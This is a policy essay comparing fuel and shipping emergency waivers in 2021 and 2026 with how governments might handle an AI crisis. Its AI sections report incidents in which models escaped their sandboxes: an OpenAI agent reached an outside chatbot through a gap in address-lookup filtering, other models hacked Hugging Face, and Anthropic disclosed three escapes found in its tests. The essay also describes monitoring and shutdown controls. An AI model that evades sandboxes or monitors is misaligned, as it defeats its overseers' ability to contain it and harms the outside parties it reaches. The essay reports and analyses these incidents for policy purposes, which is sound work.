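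*Trump To Extend Shipping Waiver For Oil, Fertilizer For 90 Days* (Dlouhy, 2026) cites an unnamed White House official who said that ships had carried an additional 90 million barrels between US ports since March. This is more than double the American Action Forum's total of 41 million. The official's later date cannot explain the whole gap, because the official attributed only 13 million barrels to the August waiver. The White House may have counted other routes, or extra cargoes on US ships. The think tank's figures are the better guide to foreign shipping on the three routes from the Gulf.

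### Savings of pennies

The American Action Forum estimated that the waiver would save the US economy $99.9 million to $110.1 million between March and November. It multiplied the volume on each route by the estimated saving from using a foreign ship: $2.80 a barrel to the West Coast, $0.63 to $0.82 to the East Coast and $1.80 to $2.30 to Puerto Rico. It then scaled the 160-day result up to eight months, assuming shipments would continue at the same pace.

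Waivers fell from about 14 a week under the blanket rule to four a week after the August limits, based on totals of about 300 and 48 in a Reuters report carried by MarineLink. The American Action Forum's method gives a saving of $67 million to $73 million for the first 160 days. If volumes then fell in line with the number of voyages, the total saving to November would be roughly $75 million to $85 million. Foreign shipowners also had to pay US income tax on these voyages without their usual exemption, which may have reduced the saving.

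Either total is tiny compared with the gasoline market. Americans use roughly 9 million b/d, so even $110 million spread over eight months of gasoline comes to about a tenth of a cent per gallon. The saving was larger on fuel that travelled by foreign ship, but at about 2 cents a gallon on the East Coast route and 7 cents on the West Coast route, it was still far smaller than the 93-cent rise in the average price.

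The American Action Forum concluded that the waiver had minimal effect on gasoline prices but still recommended extending it or repealing the Jones Act. The savings are a reasonable argument for repeal, which could produce them every year, but a weak argument for the waiver as relief from a price shock.

### The shipping industry's case

The industry argued that the waiver took work from US ships, and the East Coast figures offer some support for this. If foreign ships had only added to normal traffic, deliveries by water from the Gulf should have risen by about a seventh, but the American Action Forum found only a slight increase in April and May. Foreign tankers may therefore have replaced some US ships on this route, although some of the foreign deliveries could have come later and some US ships may have moved elsewhere. Replacement cannot explain most of the growth on the West Coast route,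 because so little had moved by water there before.

The drop in voyages after August also fits the industry's account, since checking for available US ships should have had little effect if none were free. But the government had also shortened the list of products, and the new paperwork may have deterred companies. Dlouhy reported that oil and chemical companies said the waiver had helped them move cargoes efficiently and at lower cost.

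The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents 170 companies, was more concerned about investment. "Every exception gets sold as temporary," its president, Aaron Smith, told Schuler. Smith argued that each extension gives investors reason to fear that officials could eliminate the market for US ships. This is plausible, because a ship takes years to pay for itself, but the association cited no cancelled orders or lost contracts in its statement. A waiver lasting a few weeks would worry investors much less.

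Smith also complained that the public often learns of approved voyages weeks or months later and cannot see who is asking for a waiver or why. The American Maritime Partnership asked the government to enforce the military standard for each voyage, but outsiders cannot judge whether the government does so without seeing the companies' explanations. Late publication also makes the recent voyage counts less certain.

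### Truckers' hours, 200 days later

In 2021 the trucking waiver came first, two days after the shutdown. In 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration waited until 16 September, 200 days after the war began, to relax limits on hours for drivers carrying gasoline and diesel. The delay made sense because closing a distant strait does not lengthen a driver's trip from the terminal to the filling station.

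The agency said it was acting "in anticipation of the need" for flexibility as the harvest increased demand for fuel, according to Shepardson. Diesel had just reached a record $6.29 a gallon. Longer hours could help prevent local delays but do little to lower the price.

The agency had already relaxed limits on drivers' hours for fertilizer deliveries in some states from 26 May to 26 August, in a separate response to a supply shortfall (FMCSA's *Waiver For The Transportation Of Fertilizer Products In Select States* (2026)). On 15 October it added ethanol to the fuel waiver after lobbying by fuel marketers (Harris, *FMCSA HOS Waiver Expanded for Heating Oil & Ethanol* (2026)). It also added heating oil, but only if the truck carried another fuel too and heating oil made up no more than 75 per cent of the load. The agency did not add propane, which the marketers had also requested. The waiver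 runs until 16 December.

### When a waiver has no natural end

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline waivers | 12 states and Washington, DC; 27 days | Whole country; 25 March to 15 September |
| Jones Act waivers | Two cargoes | About 340 voyages by mid-November |
| Trucking relief | Up to 40 days | 90 days for fuel, after three months for fertilizer |
| Event that would end the need | Pipeline back to normal flow | Recovery of world oil supplies |

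The Colonial waivers sometimes outlasted the need for them, but officials had an obvious reason to stop once the pipeline returned to service. In 2026 officials had no comparable endpoint. They could justify each extension with the same high prices as the last, even though the shipping waiver had done little to lower them. Ending relief while prices are high is also unpopular. Dlouhy noted that Trump's November extension came soon after midterm elections in which the cost of living was a dominant issue and the Republicans lost heavily.

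A long waiver also changes what companies expect. A refiner that counts on relief every summer has less reason to invest in making low-volatility gasoline, and one that has already invested loses part of its advantage. The Clean Air Act does not allow waivers for shortages caused by poor planning, but if waivers are granted regularly, it can be rational for companies to rely on them. Similarly, if regulators relax limits on truckers' hours whenever demand is high, distributors could have less reason to hire enough drivers for the busy season.

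Short time limits do not prevent this if an agency can renew a waiver indefinitely on much the same evidence. Officials would find it harder to stretch a test they had set in advance. EPA could, for example, have promised to end its relief once gasoline stocks had been back at their five-year average for several weeks. The August shipping rules, which followed five months of blanket permission, instead made companies justify each use of the waiver. They cut the number of voyages by about 70 per cent without ending the waiver, so a government can narrow emergency relief while the emergency continues.

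## Managing consequences or controlling the developer in an AI crisis

The Colonial shutdown and the 2026 oil shock both left people short of fuel. An AI crisis could look similar if a service that many organisations depend on stopped working, but it could also come from a system that does harm while it runs. Waivers suit an outage much better than a dangerous system, which was the concern in the main AI alarms of 2026.

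### Outages and dangerous models

An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually trains its models and runs them for customers, so in a crisis it is in Colonial's position. An outage harms people who relied on the service. A dangerous model may keep running when it should stop, spread beyond the developer's control, or reveal an existing danger, such as a flaw in widely used software.

Four questions help to show whether a government can leave the developer alone and work on the consequences:

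| Question | Colonial, May 2021 | AI service outage | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do substitutes exist? | Few near the pipeline | Rival services, older software, people | Sometimes, for the thing the model threatens |
| Do rules hold them back? | Partly | Mainly in regulated work | Rarely; time and equipment do |
| Does the developer want what the public needs? | Largely, since both wanted fuel to flow | Largely, since an idle service earns nothing | Often not, if the public needs it to stop |
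| Does the harm end when the developer acts? | Yes, after a lag | Usually, and quickly | Only if the danger has not spread and nobody else can reproduce it |

The choice between managing consequences and controlling the developer depends most on the developer's interests. Drivers worried that Colonial would restart its pipeline too late, whereas the worry with a dangerous model is that its developer will restart it too early. Helping third parties, however much, would not prevent an early restart.

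### When an AI service stops

On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT failed or slowed down for many users for much of a working day. In its incident report, OpenAI blamed a routine operating-system update that had cut many of its servers off from the network. Someone drafting an email could open a rival chatbot instead, but a company that had built OpenAI's models into its own software could switch only if it had prepared for a second supplier. People lost time and work, but the outage did not become a public emergency, so it is weak evidence of how a hospital or a power company would cope.

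In a longer AI outage, rival services would probably have too little spare capacity, as the Southeast's second pipeline did because it was already nearly full. Suppose the failed service handled 45 per cent of all AI use, which was Colonial's share of East Coast fuel, and its rivals could take on 20 per cent more work than usual. The rivals would absorb 11 of the missing 45 percentage points, or about a quarter. To absorb all of them, they would have to expand by 82 per cent immediately. These figures are only illustrative, but AI models need specialised computers, and a rival cannot install thousands of them in a week.

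Somebody would then have to decide which customers to serve first. Without government direction, the failed developer's rivals would probably favour existing customers and those who pay most. The Defense Production Act might let officials order the rivals to serve hospitals and emergency call centres first. Such an order would control the rivals and leave the failed developer free to continue its repairs.

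### A rule that could be waived in an outage

Patient privacy rules, for example, could block the use of a working substitute. Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to turn doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes, and the service fails for a week. A rival has spare capacity, but federal health privacy rules generally require the hospital to sign an agreement with any outside company that handles patient records for it, and negotiating one can take longer than the outage.

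The Department of Health and Human Services has relaxed this requirement before. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, it announced it would not penalise clinicians who used ordinary video-calling apps in good faith to treat patients remotely, even if they had no such agreement. Like the pipeline regulator's notice to Colonial, the announcement left the rule in force and suspended the penalties.

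In an AI outage, the department could offer customers of the failed service the same relief for 14 days. It could require the replacement supplier to delete the records afterwards and not train models on them, and require the hospital to log what it sent. Without that log, the relief would be as hard to evaluate as the May 2021 trucking waiver.

The relief would have the usual weaknesses of a waiver. It would not create computing capacity, connect the rival's software to the hospital's systems, or override state privacy laws, and it could not undo a leak of medical records. Doctors can type their own notes, so the hospital would need the relief most if it had already cut the staff and time for doing so, much as Colonial had lost people who could run a pipeline by hand. A hospital that had already signed a standby agreement with a second supplier would not need the waiver, and a department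 that promised relief too readily would discourage such agreements.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps data secret by relying on mathematical problems too hard to solve in any useful time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

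The public response was to manage the consequences. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic, the new standards do not share the weaknesses. NSA told operators to list where they used vulnerable methods, assess the risks and start replacing those methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the guidance also told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites widely use.

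So a substitute existed, as it did for some of Colonial's fuel, but rules were not the main obstacle to using it. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, and some devices may need new hardware because nobody can update the code that checks their software. A waiver does little to solve either problem and could even do harm. NSA wants buyers to prefer validated products, and skipping validation during a scare about encryption would be reckless.

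The switch also depends on companies the government did not command. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting it. Their support matters more than most corporate endorsements because these companies run much of the software and infrastructure that everyone else uses. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. He said that post-quantum encryption already covered about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic.

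Officials meanwhile tried to restrain the developers privately. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. The joint statement mentions no pause, but it endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

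The NSA was also considering stricter measures. It might require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit how commercial users can use AI to attack encryption, and demand to see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

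A research pause can delay the moment when someone learns enough to use the weakness in the encryption, but it cannot repair that weakness, which existed before any model found it. The value of the delay depends on how fast everyone else switches. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the warning. Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems remains the end of 2030, about 49 months after the warning. A two-month pause would cover more than a quarter of the labs' schedule but only 4 per cent of Britain's.

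The delay also gives Chinese developers time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and if the 90-day gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. The source may want the pause to end, and estimates of the gap are rough, but the objection does not depend on the exact number, because a pause that covers three companies protects the public only until someone outside them catches up.

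The warning had consequences of its own. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and outsiders had to work from fragments of information. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government would not name the affected algorithms and that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Officials had to warn people without helping attackers or causing panic. This was harder than choosing their words about the fuel shortage in May 2021, because drivers could see whether a pump worked, while a bank cannot tell which part of its encryption is weak unless it is told.

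Officials were less alarmed than investors. NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and Whitehouse did not think criminals could exploit the discovery. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These accounts can all be true, because a flaw that takes enormous computing resources to exploit would affect governments long before bank customers.

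### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September after one of them got around its controls. The fullest account is *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. On 20 September, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) was working on a search task inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and reached a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

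OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also reported. This was the second such halt in three months. OpenAI blocked the route in two separate layers of defence and said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running.

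OpenAI decided to stop, and according to its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause ended on 1 October. There is no sign that an agency ordered the pause or its end. OpenAI told the public on 25 September, five days after the escape, and it is unclear whether officials heard sooner. California requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but an escape that hurt nobody may not qualify.

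OpenAI therefore had about as much control over its restart as Colonial had over the pipeline, but the pressures were reversed. Colonial's shutdown hurt millions of people who could complain to their governors. OpenAI's customers kept their service, so the pause mostly hurt OpenAI, and the people an early restart might have harmed had no way of knowing about it. OpenAI also had investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

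OpenAI did stop, and it publicly disclosed an embarrassing incident, which counts in favour of leaving developers in charge. But that July its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed three escapes after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, according to 北京商报. Two affected companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Nobody can manage the consequences of an incident they don't know about, so even the indirect approach needs a duty on developers to report quickly. Anyone could see that the pipeline had stopped in May 2021, but the government may learn that a model has escaped only if the developer reports it.

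The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes controls that OpenAI set out in November. The company now trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the network. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. No regulator could review evidence and issue an order that fast, so a government that wants fast shutdowns has to require the mechanism in advance and leave someone inside the company free to use it, as Colonial's control room supervisor was free to shut down the pipeline.

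### Powers the government has and wants

No federal law gives an agency general power to approve or recall AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
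|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A power over releases would not by itself have covered the September incident, because the model was still in training. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have learned of it the same day, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long time in a field where two developers halted work over escapes within one summer.

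The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA's scrutiny was, in some ways, "like a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the government already has more control over AI developers than it ever tried to exert over Colonial, and with less legal authority. A developer that depends on federal goodwill may feel obliged to comply with government requests.

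The government has also tried open pressure. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Act's priority and allocation powers suit a dispute like that one, which was about making a developer supply more than it wanted to, but they would be awkward for making a developer stop.

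### Plans for AI emergencies

Most published preparations for an AI crisis do not try to control the developer's decisions. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents, which mainly explain how to help victims contain an attack and recover. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other critical services. The companies called for collective action to strengthen defences.

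Researchers have paid more attention to control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. All three involve dangerous models. Planning for a long outage has received less attention, perhaps because an outage sounds like an ordinary business problem. Yet agencies could prepare waivers most easily for an outage, since they could draft the terms in advance.

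### The case for indirect measures

Indirect measures work whatever the source of the danger. Better encryption protects a bank from an American model, a Chinese one or a criminal with a stolen copy, whereas an order to a California company stops only that company. Officials don't have to judge whether a model is safe, and the bank's own engineers know where its encryption is. Agencies can also act before the facts are clear, as the Transportation Department did when it relaxed limits on truckers' hours two days into the shutdown.

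Work that starts early can still finish too late. NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means, so an organisation that switches encryption in 2027 will not protect messages recorded in 2026. Delay is a greater problem with a model that can copy itself from one network to another in minutes, because defenders who need months to update a hospital's computers would have barely started.

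Moral hazard is the other serious objection. If governments and customers always deal with the damage, a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents. The August warning was sound advice, but in it companies whose models make attacks cheaper were asking hospitals and waterworks to pay for more defence. This criticism does not fit the encryption case, where the flaw was nobody's fault and the labs did the public a service by finding it first, but it fits the Hugging Face hack much better. Liability of the kind in the SAFE AI draft would let the government help the victims and still make the developer pay.

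### The case for control

The argument for controlling the developer is strongest when harm cannot be undone and the developer would rather continue. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and interrupted no customer's service, whereas a leaked method for breaking encryption cannot be recalled. When a mistaken halt means a delay of days and a mistaken restart could do far more harm, it makes sense for someone other than the developer to be able to insist on the halt. The risks were more evenly balanced with Colonial, because staying shut emptied filling stations and restarting too early could have ruptured a line.

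Controlling the developer requires expertise, and the government has little of it outside the NSA. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal body able to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. But the agency also breaks codes as part of its work, so seeing every new weakness first would give it a reason to keep some of them secret. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor. An evaluator with the necessary skills and no use for the weaknesses would inspire more trust, if one existed.

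Restrictions such as a clearance rule could also exclude people who understand the problem, because US developers employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and lose access to it. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian said of NSA's plans. He expects foreign developers to continue the research that Americans could not do. The US government tried to control advanced encryption software in the 1990s and failed. Control is more likely to work for a model that runs on one company's computers than for an idea that other researchers can work out independently.

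Another difficulty is that the encryption response began when Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the government what they had found, and they lost weeks of research as a result. The next developer to find something alarming may wait longer to report it. A legal duty to report would reduce the temptation to delay, but an agency would still need a way to discover what a company had not reported.

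An open-ended halt can drift as the 2026 waivers did. The gasoline waivers at least rested on a statute, and EPA published letters giving its findings, the area covered and the end date. The government has published no legal basis for the cryptography pause, nor an end date or a test for ending it.
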